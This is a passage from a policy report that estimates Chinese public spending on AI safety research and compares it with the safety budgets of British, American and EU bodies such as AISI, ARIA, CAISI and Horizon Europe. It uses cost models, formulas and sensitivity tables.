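| Total, million yuan a year | 27 | 251 | calculated |

None of the staff assumptions in either column looks unreasonable, but together they make staff costs nine times as high in the high column as in the low one. Staff account for about 90 percent of both totals, so an analyst with limited time would learn more from researching staff than server prices. Server prices matter more if the safety team trains large models itself, since a thousand servers would cost 258 million yuan a year, more than all the staff in the high column.

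These totals also spread the price of servers over five years. A laboratory that buys ten new servers pays 12.9 million yuan in the first year and nothing in the next four, apart from electricity and repairs, whereas the table counts 2.6 million every year. Government accounts record actual payments, so any comparison with them should allow for this difference.

Finally, the analyst has to multiply the total by the share that public money covers. If that share were only a quarter, as with the brain science centre's direct appropriation, the low figure would fall to 7 million yuan. If public money covered everything, the high figure would stay at 251 million. A reasonable-looking procedure can therefore produce a range for one laboratory in which the top is more than 30 times the bottom.

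### Why one paper in ten is not a tenth of the money

The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier AI safety research, according to ChinaTalk. This is one of the few firm figures available, but it doesn't establish how much the laboratory spends on that research.

The laboratory accounts for a tenth of China's safety papers in the database, but this doesn't show what share of its own budget goes to safety. Suppose the database contains 300 papers and 30 are from the laboratory. If the laboratory publishes 600 papers on all subjects over the same period, safety makes up 5 percent of its papers. If it publishes 150, safety makes up 20 percent. The database doesn't cover the laboratory's other papers, so it can't be used to work out the actual percentage.

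Multiplying the laboratory's safety budget by ten, because it publishes a tenth of the papers, gives China's total only if its papers cost as much on average as those from elsewhere. Suppose the laboratory spends 60 million yuan on its 30 papers, because it employs full-time researchers and runs large experiments. The other 270 papers come mostly from university groups that rely on students, and cost 300,000 yuan each, or 81 million in total. China then spends 141 million yuan, of which the laboratory accounts for 43 percent. Multiplying by ten would give 600 million, more than four times the true figure. If the laboratory's papers cost less than average, the estimate would be too low.

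Papers with authors from several institutions are also hard to attribute, since each institution can claim the whole paper. And the laboratory pays for work that may produce no papers, such as maintaining the Shu'an platform. Still, the database shows that the laboratory is a significant producer of safety research, so a national total that excludes it has a large gap.

### CnAISDA and the cost of borrowed people

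The Chinese name of CnAISDA ends in the word for "network" (网络), which is more accurate than the English "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CnAISDA's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. As of June 2025 it had no formal secretariat.

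Canada, France and India, like China, gave the role of a national AI safety institute to several existing organisations. Britain and the United States created new government bodies, whose costs are much easier to establish.

In a network like CnAISDA, the members' home institutions bear most of the cost. Tsinghua pays for the day its professor spends preparing for a meeting with foreign experts, and CAICT probably buys the ticket when its researcher flies there. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the launch event in Paris in February 2025, so they may have paid for it. CnAISDA's leaders claim to have the Chinese government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but it is unclear whether that support includes money or only permission to speak for China.

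An analyst might interpret this as in the following invented example. Suppose 24 experts from six institutions each spend a tenth of their time on the network, or 2.4 full-time jobs in total. At a full cost of 1 million yuan per job, plus 1.6 million for travel and events, the network would cost 4 million yuan a year, while the six institutions' combined budgets would be 6 billion.

| What the analyst records | Million yuan |
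|---|---|
| CnAISDA's own budget | 0 |
| Travel and events only | 1.6 |
| The experts' time, travel and events | 4 |
| The full budgets of all members | 6,000 |

Valuing the experts' time at zero is wrong because their institutions pay for it and could have used it for something else. It would also make a country that uses a network look as if it did nothing, compared with a country that pays the same people through a new agency. The 1.6 million figure is defensible if the question is how much extra money the network required, since the institutions would have paid the salaries anyway. But then the analyst must treat other countries' seconded staff the same way.

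Adding up the members' budgets gives a far worse estimate. Tsinghua teaches students in dozens of subjects. CCID, an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and provides testing services to the military industry. Almost none of this work concerns AI safety, and the total in the example is 1,500 times the cost of the network.

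Even the 4 million yuan may not be research spending. Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, and they found few signs that it would test models itself. An analyst who counts only research could therefore leave out most of CnAISDA's costs.

The member institutions do the testing. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all evaluated models, in some cases for outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image, and in others for advice on making dangerous chemicals. The first kind of test counts as AI safety only under the broad definition, and the second counts under both. A budget line for "model evaluation" at any of these institutions could cover both kinds of test.

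This spending belongs in the members' figures, whether or not they are part of a network. If an analyst has already counted the full cost of the laboratory's safety staff, adding the hours they spend on CnAISDA would count part of their salaries twice. If CnAISDA later gets a secretariat, it could include Tsinghua staff, and its costs might then appear in the university's accounts rather than in a separate budget.

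### Three other bodies

For BAAI, CAICT and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the right treatment depends on which of the following situations applies:

| Situation | What an outsider knows | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A budget exists but is unpublished | Spending is above zero | "Unknown", or an estimate from staff and computing |
| Only the total is public | Safety spending can't exceed the total | A range with the total as its ceiling |
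| There is no separate budget | Other institutions bear the cost | A share of their costs, counted once |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to belong in the first row, and CnAISDA belongs in the last. A blank spreadsheet cell doesn't show this difference, and many programs count blanks as zero when they add up a column.

CAICT is a very large think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the ministry's accounts are the natural place to look for its funding. They could list CAICT separately or include it in a larger line, where it would be hard to identify. In Shanghai, for example, the commission's combined table includes the brain science centre's 57 million yuan under "special basic research" without naming the centre, so only someone who also has the centre's own budget can recognise it. Even a complete total for CAICT would give only a loose upper limit on its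 safety spending, because the academy works on information and communications technology in general.

BAAI's legal form is harder to establish. Singer and colleagues call it a government-backed research centre, but that does not specify its legal form. If it is a public institution under a city department, it probably has a budget like that of the brain science centre. If it is a separately registered non-profit, public support could instead appear as a grant in some department's accounts, perhaps on a line with many other recipients. BAAI also trains models such as Emu3.5, so its total budget would include the computing for these models, which could easily cost more than all its safety work.

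Private donations could pay for some of the work at institutes like these, and an analyst would have to subtract them to calculate public spending. These donations are probably small. ChinaTalk puts donations to Chinese charities at about $21 billion in 2023, of which roughly a tenth went to scientific research of every kind. Large foreign donations are also unlikely. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and in the following years many Chinese non-profits went from mostly foreign to mostly domestic funding. Income from companies, such as payments for product testing, could matter more.

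The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is the only one of the three bodies whose total budget would reveal much about safety spending, because safety appears to be its main purpose. Singer and colleagues describe it as an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing and think it evaluates Chinese models. Some of its budget would presumably go to governance work rather than research, but an analyst would not have to separate its safety work from telecommunications or the training of large commercial-style models.

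Its total could still be too low. The institute's director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If the academy pays his salary, the city gets part of his work on AI safety without paying for it, and the same may be true of other researchers with two affiliations. A full account of the institute's costs would then have to include spending by both the city and the academy.

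## What range the evidence allows for AI safety

No published estimate of Chinese public spending on AI safety research is known. The available figures count research papers and charitable donations. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that neither measures funding for AI safety. ChinaTalk puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, but that is private money from outside China. An estimate for China would most likely come from Concordia AI, whose newsletter discussed AI safety funding in October 2026.

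Anyone who wants a number therefore has to calculate one, and has to assume at least one of the inputs.

### The formula

For each channel of public money, the analyst multiplies the yearly budget by the share that goes to AI, and then by the share of the AI money that goes to safety. The total is the sum over all channels, minus any money that appears twice:

safety spending = sum of (B × a × s) − D

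| Term | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B, yearly budget | Public money the channel pays out in a year, without company co-funding | Good for the NSFC and the national totals, poor for laboratories |
| a, AI share | Part of the budget that pays for AI research | Estimates for 2018 between 0.7 and 13 percent, depending on the channel and the test |
| s, safety share | Part of the AI money that pays for safety research, under a stated definition | No measurement for any whole channel |
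| D, double counting | Money that appears in two budgets, such as a central transfer that a city also lists | Depends on which records the analyst adds up |

The safety share is the least well-supported term in the estimate, and it can't be chosen separately from the AI share. Suppose AI research totals 1 billion yuan under a strict definition, and 20 million of that (2 percent) is for safety. Under a looser definition that includes smart greenhouses and warehouse robots, the total is 10 billion. If the extra 9 billion contains no safety research, safety spending is still 20 million, but its share falls to 0.2 percent. An analyst who applies the 2 percent to the looser total gets 200 million, ten times too much.

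The definition of research is another complication. For companies, Colvin and colleagues take theirs from the US National Science Foundation, which excludes adapting an existing product to a customer's needs or some other outside requirement. By this standard, a company that adjusts its chatbot's filter because a regulator has banned new topics would be doing compliance work. So even the broad definition of AI safety, which includes content control, leaves out some of what companies do to control content.

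The formula also misses safety research outside whatever the analyst calls AI, such as work on driverless cars if these count as robotics.

### An illustration with the 2018 totals

The table applies an assumed safety share of 1 to 3 percent to the two estimates of Chinese public AI research spending in 2018, in million dollars:

| Estimate | AI research | Safety at 1 percent | Safety at 3 percent |
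|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, low end | 1,700 | 17 | 51 |
| CSET, high end | 5,700 | 57 | 171 |
| IDA, identified projects | 138 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

CSET's range implies spending of $17 to 171 million on AI safety, while IDA's count implies $1.4 to 4.1 million. The highest figure is about 120 times the lowest. The difference between CSET's highest total for AI spending and IDA's total accounts for a factor of 41, and the range of assumed safety shares accounts for a factor of 3. Because these figures are calculated by applying assumed shares to old totals, they don't establish what China spends on AI safety today.

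IDA's $138 million is a lower bound for spending on AI research, but taking 1 percent of it, or $1.4 million, does not give a lower bound for safety. The AI megaproject's 2018 call accounts for 59 percent of the $138 million, and none of its tasks was mainly about safety, so the safety share of the identified projects could be well under 1 percent. Spreading the megaproject money over its three to five years also lowers the AI total to between $72 million and $83 million a year, and 1 percent of that is less than $1 million.

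Military research could raise the top of the range. In the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, 308.8 billion yuan of science spending was not itemised. Acharya and Arnold presume that at least some of this was military. For an upper bound, they treat all of it as military, though they consider this highly unlikely. They also assume that 60 percent of it was for research and that 1 to 10 percent of that research was on AI. Their combined civilian and military range is $2.0 to 8.4 billion, which would give $20 to 252 million for safety if the same 1 to 3 percent share applied. But nothing is known about the safety share of Chinese military AI research, and much of the work labelled safety in a weapons programme may be ordinary reliability testing.

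Growth in the science budget has a limited effect on the estimate. Scaling CSET's civilian range to the 2025 science budget, with the AI shares unchanged, gives $25 million to $240 million for safety.

### Evidence for the safety share

No study is known to have measured what share of Chinese AI research money goes to safety. The published calls allow a partial substitute, because four of the AI megaproject's calls, from 2018 to 2022, included a budget and a list of tasks. Together they planned 2,436 million yuan for 75 tasks. If each task got an equal share of its call's budget, the shares look like this:

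| Tasks counted as safety | Million yuan | Share of the four budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks mainly about alignment, loss of control or severe misuse | 0 | 0% |
| AI safety theory and verification (2020) | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| The same, plus data security and privacy (2021) | 50.9 | 2.1% |
| The same, plus legislation for trustworthy AI (2022) | 80.4 | 3.3% |

The assumed 1 to 3 percent fits the middle and broad definitions of AI safety quite well, at least in this programme, but looks too high under the narrow definition. The table leaves out safety work inside tasks on other subjects, such as the interpretability topic in the 2022 task on foundation models. Including that topic would add about 0.2 percentage points if it received a seventh of the task's money.

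The NSFC's generative AI programme of December 2023 gives much higher shares, a sixth under the narrow definition and half under the middle one. But the four megaproject calls had about 800 times as much money, and pooling the two programmes still gives a share of only 1.1 percent under the middle definition. A better argument for a higher share is that the NSFC programme is newer. In the megaproject's June 2026 call, up to 3 of 43 projects (7 percent) were to deal with hallucinations, so safety's share may have risen since 2022, but the call has no published budget to confirm this.

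Research papers could provide another measure. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. The assumed range of 1 to 3 percent would fit if Chinese researchers published between 1,900 and 5,700 AI papers that month. This comparison somewhat understates safety's share, because Concordia AI's criteria exclude most work on smaller models, while a count of all AI papers would include it.

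Any such share could also go out of date quickly. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) summarises a report on AI research in the first quarter of 2026, which found that research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. If safety becomes a popular topic, its share could rise within a year or two, and it could fall just as fast.

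### A check from the number of papers

Another way to estimate the state's annual spending is to multiply the number of safety papers a year by the cost per paper and the share of that cost that public money covers. This method doesn't use the 2018 totals.

The number of Chinese AI safety papers has grown fast. *The State of AI Safety in China* reported an average of nearly 15 a month over the six months before May 2024, on subjects such as making language models forget dangerous knowledge and testing them for power-seeking. EconoTimes gives about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. At those rates, researchers would publish between 432 and 684 papers a year, but the two months may not be typical because AI researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines.

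A reasonable range for the cost of a paper seems to be 100,000 to 2 million yuan. The lower figure is the cost per paper if a team produces five from a 500,000 yuan grant like those in the NSFC's generative AI programme. The upper figure would pay for about two years of a well-paid researcher's time, including running costs. The calculation uses a public share of 50 to 90 percent because 20 of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI identified, or 71 percent, are at universities.

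| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 432 | 684 |
| Cost per paper, yuan | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Total cost, million yuan | 43 | 1,368 |
| Public share (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Public cost, million yuan | 22 | 1,231 |
| Public cost, million dollars | 3 | 183 |

The top of this range is close to the $171 million in CSET's range, but this is a coincidence. Ranges this wide overlap easily, and the two cover spending eight years apart.

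The check is more useful for testing extreme claims. If China's public spending on this research were only $1 million a year, each of 432 papers would have cost the state less than 16,000 yuan, hardly enough for a few months of a student's living costs. If it were $1 billion, each of 684 papers would have cost almost 10 million yuan. Neither is plausible for research that appears in papers. The 2018 totals are also evidence against the $1 billion figure, which is about 18 percent of even CSET's highest figure for civilian AI research. A total that included content control, or a lot of unpublished work at state institutes, could be larger than the paper count suggests.

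Company money distorts the check because authors' affiliations don't show who paid. About 60 percent of AI papers have authors from more than one institution, according to Caixin. Suppose a paper has four university authors and one company author, and costs 1 million yuan. The company pays 700,000 for computing and the university pays 300,000 for everyone's time. The paper is 80 percent public by authorship but 30 percent public by funding. The opposite error is also possible, since a company may run its experiments on computing that a city has subsidised.

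The company share may also be growing. Concordia AI's newsletter for 15 October 2026 lists a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, among its topics. If such departments publish more, the number of papers will rise without any additional public spending.

A database full of student papers, by contrast, would make the estimate too high, because these papers can cost much less than the assumed minimum. To use invented numbers, a doctoral student who receives a stipend of 60,000 yuan and writes two papers in a year costs 30,000 yuan per paper, before computing and supervision. The stipend may also come from an education budget, in which case the paper check includes it but the formula, which starts from research budgets, does not. An analyst who wants the two methods to agree has to decide whether training a student counts as funding research.

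The growth in papers since 2024 also does not show that funding grew at the same rate. Some of that growth could come from researchers who moved from other subjects with their existing grants, or who now write code and text faster with AI.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing the inputs to a middle case one at a time can show which ones deserve more research. For the middle case, suppose that in 2018 AI received 2 percent of the money for basic research and 6 percent of the money for applied research and development, and that safety received 2 percent of the AI money. Public spending on AI safety would then have been $68 million.

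| Input changed | Range tried | Result, million dollars | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share, wide range | 0.1–10% | 3.4–342 | 100 |
| AI total | IDA's count instead of the extrapolated total | 2.8–68 | 25 |
| AI share of applied research and development | 3–10% | 36–112 | 3.1 |
| Safety share, narrow range | 1–3% | 34–103 | 3.0 |
| Official research total | up to 13% higher | 68–77 | 1.1 |
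| AI share of basic research | 1–3% | 67–70 | 1.1 |

The safety share appears twice because its rank depends on the range assumed for it. With a range of 1 to 3 percent, it adds much less uncertainty than the choice between IDA's count and CSET's extrapolation. But even under the narrow definition, the share in published calls runs from zero to a sixth, so 0.1 to 10 percent better reflects what outsiders know. With that wider range, the safety share is the largest source of uncertainty.

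Double counting isn't in the table because its size depends on the method. It should be small in an estimate that starts from the finance ministry's national totals, which presumably include each payment once, but it can be very large in one that adds up announcements.

The check based on paper counts depends most on the cost per paper, whose range changes the result by a factor of 20. The ranges for the public share and the number of papers change it by factors of only 1.8 and 1.6, so a more exact paper count would hardly improve the estimate.

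The safety share is also one of the easier inputs to improve. An analyst could draw 500 AI grants at random from the NSFC's records and read the abstracts, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. If 10 of the grants were about safety, the estimated share would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 percent. This would be a share of grants, not of money, and would cover only the NSFC. But it would be a measurement where there is now a guess, and a second reader could check the classification.

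### What has a floor and what rests on assumption

Identified grants can provide a lower bound because anyone can look up their titles and amounts. Those found so far total only 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) under the narrow definition, for the NSFC's alignment project, and about 27 million yuan under the middle one. Nearly all of the 27 million is the equal share of the 2020 megaproject task on AI safety, spread over several years.

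These sums come from calls for proposals, so they won't be a true lower bound until someone has matched them to awards and confirmed what the projects were about. A systematic search of the NSFC's ordinary grants would almost certainly raise the total.

Outsiders cannot document any minimum above zero for safety spending at the state-backed laboratories. The low estimate for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, based on invented staff numbers, was 27 million yuan a year, as much as all of these planned grants combined. Whether this one laboratory's safety spending exceeds the total in the public lists depends on how many people it employs.

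Some city grants have published amounts, but a national figure for local spending requires an assumption about how cities divide their AI budgets. The local share of general science spending would suggest tripling the central grants to account for local money, but that is too much if the work is concentrated in a few universities and laboratories that depend on central money.

An estimate should keep identified grants separate from assumed amounts. Adding 27 million yuan of planned grants to, for example, 200 million of assumed laboratory spending gives 227 million, which looks more precise than it is. Separate figures are more useful because the grant total can only rise as people find more grants, while better evidence could move the assumed amount in either direction.

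## What the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models and researches ways to make them safer, has a published budget of £66 million a year. No Chinese institute is known to publish a comparable figure. But AISI is only one of several bodies through which Britain funds safety research, and no complete official total is known for the United Kingdom, the United States or the European Union. In all three, some safety funding has its own budget line and some is included in much larger sums.

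### The AI Security Institute

The £66 million comes from the AI Security Institute's *About* page, which also mentions more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants. The figure is a budget rather than actual spending, and the page doesn't break it down, so it is unclear whether it includes any of the grants.

Most of AISI's computing comes on top of its budget. AISI has priority access to public computers in a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but the programme also serves many other users, so only part of its value should count as safety spending. If AISI used 1 percent of the programme's capacity over five years (an invented share), its computing would be worth £3 million a year.

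The 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. AISI's yearly budget of £66 million lies between the two, so the yearly budget and the £240 million are very probably the same money, at least for the years the review covers.

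In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement describes this money in one sentence and doesn't give a spending period. If spread over three or four years, it would add £30 to 40 million a year and bring the institute's funding to roughly £100 million a year.

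AISI's £120 million was 29 percent of a package that the trade association techUK describes in *Budget Bytes* (2026) as more than £415 million for "AI security". The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. These projects mostly use AI to defend against biological threats and cyberattacks, and they do little to make AI itself safer. The English term "AI security" can therefore cause the same confusion as *anquan*, and someone who translated it into Chinese and back could easily mistake the whole £415 million for spending on AI safety.

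The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies provide this support, and the credits' value depends on the prices they set.

Another item in the same Budget is harder to classify. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. The unit deals with loss of control, which falls under the narrow definition of AI safety. But its work is closer to policing than to research, so a strict count would leave it out.

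AISI's actual spending is harder to find than its budget. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2025–26. In the overview of its annual report, DSIT (2026) describes the institute's output, including tests of more than 30 models, but not its cost. In July 2026 the government said that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. Tracking the institute's spending over time will therefore require two sets of accounts, and a fall in DSIT's AI spending after the move won't necessarily mean that Britain has cut its spending.

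### The Alignment Project and its partners' money

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on alignment and human control of AI, all of which fits the narrow definition. The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners brought it to £27 million in February 2026.

Much of the £27 million total isn't British public money. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several foundations and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes among the backers. OpenAI contributes £5.6 million, or 21 percent. That leaves at most £21.4 million from the British state, and the amount is lower if any of the other backers contributed to the total. No breakdown of their contributions is known.

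The British part may come from three budgets, since UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency for high-risk research, both support the fund alongside AISI. Adding the Alignment Project to the budgets of all three bodies would count their contributions twice. The "over £15 million in grants" on AISI's page is probably the fund's original size, because the institute says it can "mobilize" that money. If so, the figure includes partners' money and is already part of the £27 million.

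It is also unclear how much of the £27 million the fund has committed. AISI's February announcement and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* both describe the sum as available, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives more than £27 million as the amount awarded in the first round, to over 60 projects. A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026, and if the £27 million was meant for both rounds, the first-round awards must be smaller than the website suggests. If it all went to the first 60 projects, they received an average of about £450,000 each, which is plausible for grants of up to £1 million.

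The grantees work in eight countries. They include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford. The British-funded part of their grants counts as British spending on AI safety research, but not as spending on research done in Britain.

AISI has also run smaller schemes, including a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. The UK government described the fund as a programme on AI security threats, from misuse to failures in critical systems. The money may come out of the institute's regular budget, so adding it to the £66 million could count it twice.

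### A safety programme that changed its subject

ARIA also has a safety programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million, or £12 to 20 million a year if it lasts three to five years. The programme began as an attempt to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees like those engineers want for a bridge or an aircraft. This is verification work and fits the middle definition, as does the AI safety task in China's 2020 megaproject call.

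ARIA has since changed the programme's direction because, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, AI progressed faster than expected and international agreement on the original safety approach became less likely. It moved £18 million, or 31 percent of the programme's total, from adapting machine-learning models to building software tools. It also put more emphasis on making society more resilient by using AI to check that critical computer systems are secure.

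A call in May 2026 offered £2 million to £3.5 million per team for this kind of work, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The £22 million is part of the programme's £59 million.

Some of these projects still concern AI safety. ARIA's examples range from containing AI agents, which counts even under the narrow definition, to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, which is ordinary computer security and doesn't count under any of the three definitions. The programme's budget has stayed at £59 million, but the part that pays for AI safety has probably fallen. An analyst who still relied on a 2024 classification of the programme would now overstate British safety spending.

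### The rest of British AI research

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Like the Chinese figures, this total does not separate safety research from other AI work. UKRI-backed AI work includes detecting faults on railways and analysing brain scans, and some of the £1.6 billion pays for work UKRI does on behalf of DSIT. UKRI also funds AI from other parts of its budget.

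An analyst would have to search UKRI's grants and read the abstracts to find the safety share, as with the NSFC. If that share were 1 to 3 percent, the range assumed for China, safety would get £4 to 12 million a year. This estimate is no better supported than the Chinese one, but it suggests that most of Britain's public money for AI safety goes through AISI and ARIA, where it is much easier to see.

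Adding up every published sum for AISI, the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and Safeguarded AI gives £554 million:

£240m + £66m + £120m + £15m + £27m + £5m + £59m + £22m = £554m

This figure counts some money two or three times, includes companies' contributions and mixes yearly budgets with totals for several years. A more careful estimate adds £12 to 20 million for Safeguarded AI to AISI's £66 million, giving £78 to 86 million a year. The new £120 million could raise this to £108 to 126 million. Both ranges leave out UKRI's ordinary grants, shared computing and whatever UKRI adds to the Alignment Project.

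### The American centre with a ceiling of $10 million

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September 2026. Of that, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. These figures come from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives ask for full funding in 2027.

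Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the law. Under that statement, NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI work, and "up to" $10 million of its money is for expanding that work through CAISI. CAISI could therefore receive less than $10 million without NIST breaking its instructions. Adding the two amounts to get $65 million would almost certainly count CAISI's funding twice.

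NIST's total is a poor guide to its research spending. Its main research account grew by $392 million, or 46 percent, in 2026, but NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that all of this growth came from $405 million for outside projects chosen by Congress. The budget for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The account's growth is therefore not evidence that spending on AI safety grew.

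CAISI doesn't work only on safety either. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for it: the secure deployment of American AI, its protection from adversaries, the adoption of AI in the United States, support for American AI abroad, and tracking competition with China. According to the US Department of Commerce, the centre is also industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, and develops guidelines for measuring and improving their security. The testing fits the middle definition, but a report on how many businesses use AI would not fit any of the definitions. No published breakdown of its spending by task is known.

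The $55 million for all of NIST's AI work is also mixed. It covers interpretability, testing and security, but also general research and measurement by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs its own AI programme alongside CAISI.

US Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is ten times its current maximum, but it is one legislator's view of what the centre needs, so it shouldn't appear in any table of spending.

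### American research grants and defence

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the nearest American equivalent of the NSFC, has funded at least one programme dedicated to safety. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme on machine-learning systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supplied part of the money, so the public contribution was less than $20 million. The Alignment Project's total also includes non-public money. The NSF programme is too old to show what the agency spends on safety today.

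The NSF funds its other safety research through ordinary grants for computer science and AI. The AI category in the official US classification has no subdivision for safety, so finding this research would take the same kind of search as for UKRI or the NSFC.

American defence research is more open than China's. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) publishes yearly budget documents that list many research programmes separately. One former programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. This counts as robustness work under the middle definition. An analyst could add up the budgets of such programmes to get a useful lower bound on spending.

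But much of the military's work on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as intended, takes place when the armed forces develop and test a particular weapon. If a drone's navigation software needs 200 hours of safety trials, the cost may be included in the drone's budget and not listed separately. The drone-swarm task in China's 2020 megaproject call had the same problem. Classified programmes would be missing altogether.

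### European regulation and research

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its staff are regulators, so their salaries don't belong in a total for safety research. The AI Office tests models to check whether companies comply with the law, whereas AISI describes itself as a research organisation. An engineer who tests a model for dangerous abilities in Brussels may still do much the same work as one at AISI in London. An analyst can include both kinds of testing or exclude both, but including only the British kind would make the EU look less active than it is.

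The office also buys outside expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, covering risks such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. The subjects are narrow, but the contractors would mainly help enforce the law.

Most EU research money comes from Horizon Europe, which has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021 to 2027 and covers fields from cancer to space. Its work programmes list a planned budget and an expected number of projects for each topic. This is more detail than the Chinese megaproject's 2026 guideline gives, and it would allow a decent bottom-up count of topics on safe or trustworthy AI. However, planned budgets are not actual spending, and a topic on trustworthy AI may also require the system to be fast, energy-efficient and useful to European industry.

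The Digital Europe programme, with around €8 billion over the same seven years, mainly helps organisations adopt digital technology. It helps fund facilities where companies can test AI products for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. Their combined budget is about €220 million over five years, or €44 million a year, with roughly half from the EU and half from member states. Adding the full amount to a list of national programmes would count the member states' half twice. Much of the testing checks whether a product works at all, so the EU's share, about €22 million a year, is an upper limit on its safety spending there.

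National research programmes are another source of funding, but they don't pass through the EU budget, so a figure for "Europe" that counts only EU money leaves them out. France's safety institute is a network, like CnAISDA, and part of the spending there is salaries in the members' general budgets.

### Yearly figures side by side

The British figures are the easiest to turn into a safety estimate, because two programmes with safety as their main purpose have published totals. Ordinary research grants from UKRI, the NSF and Horizon Europe mix safety with other work about as much as China's do, and safety testing inside weapons programmes is also mixed with other spending. The table gives the published sums per year. Where the period is unknown, the number of years in brackets is an assumption. "Not added up" means the money is spread over many grants or budget entries, not that it is zero.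 The rows overlap, so they can't be summed.

| Money | Yearly amount | Status | What it covers | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, regular budget | £66m | budgeted | staff and research, perhaps grants; shared computing is extra | middle, mostly narrow |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £30–40m (3–4 years) | announced | testing, research and standards | middle |
| Alignment Project, with partners | £9–13.5m (2–3 years) | at least partly awarded | grants | narrow |
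| Safeguarded AI | £12–20m (3–5 years) | partly awarded | grants | middle, partly outside all three |
| UKRI funding for AI | £400m for all AI | committed | grants | safety share unknown |
| CAISI | at most $10m | appropriated | testing, guidelines and policy work | middle, partly outside all three |
| NIST's AI work, including CAISI | at least $55m | appropriated | research and measurement | middle, partly outside all three |
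| NSF safety research | not added up | – | grants | mostly middle |
| US defence research on AI assurance | not added up | – | research contracts and weapons testing | middle |
| AI Office technical assistance | €3m (3 years) | announced | contractors who support enforcement | narrow |
| EU testing facilities | €44m, about half from the EU | committed | product testing | middle, partly outside all three |
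| Horizon Europe topics on trustworthy AI | not added up | – | grants | mostly middle |

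## How comparisons between China and other governments go wrong

In July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, told an audience in Washington that "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Commentators later compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's research plans, as though the Chinese state were going to spend it all on AI research.

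### How the $70 billion figure changed

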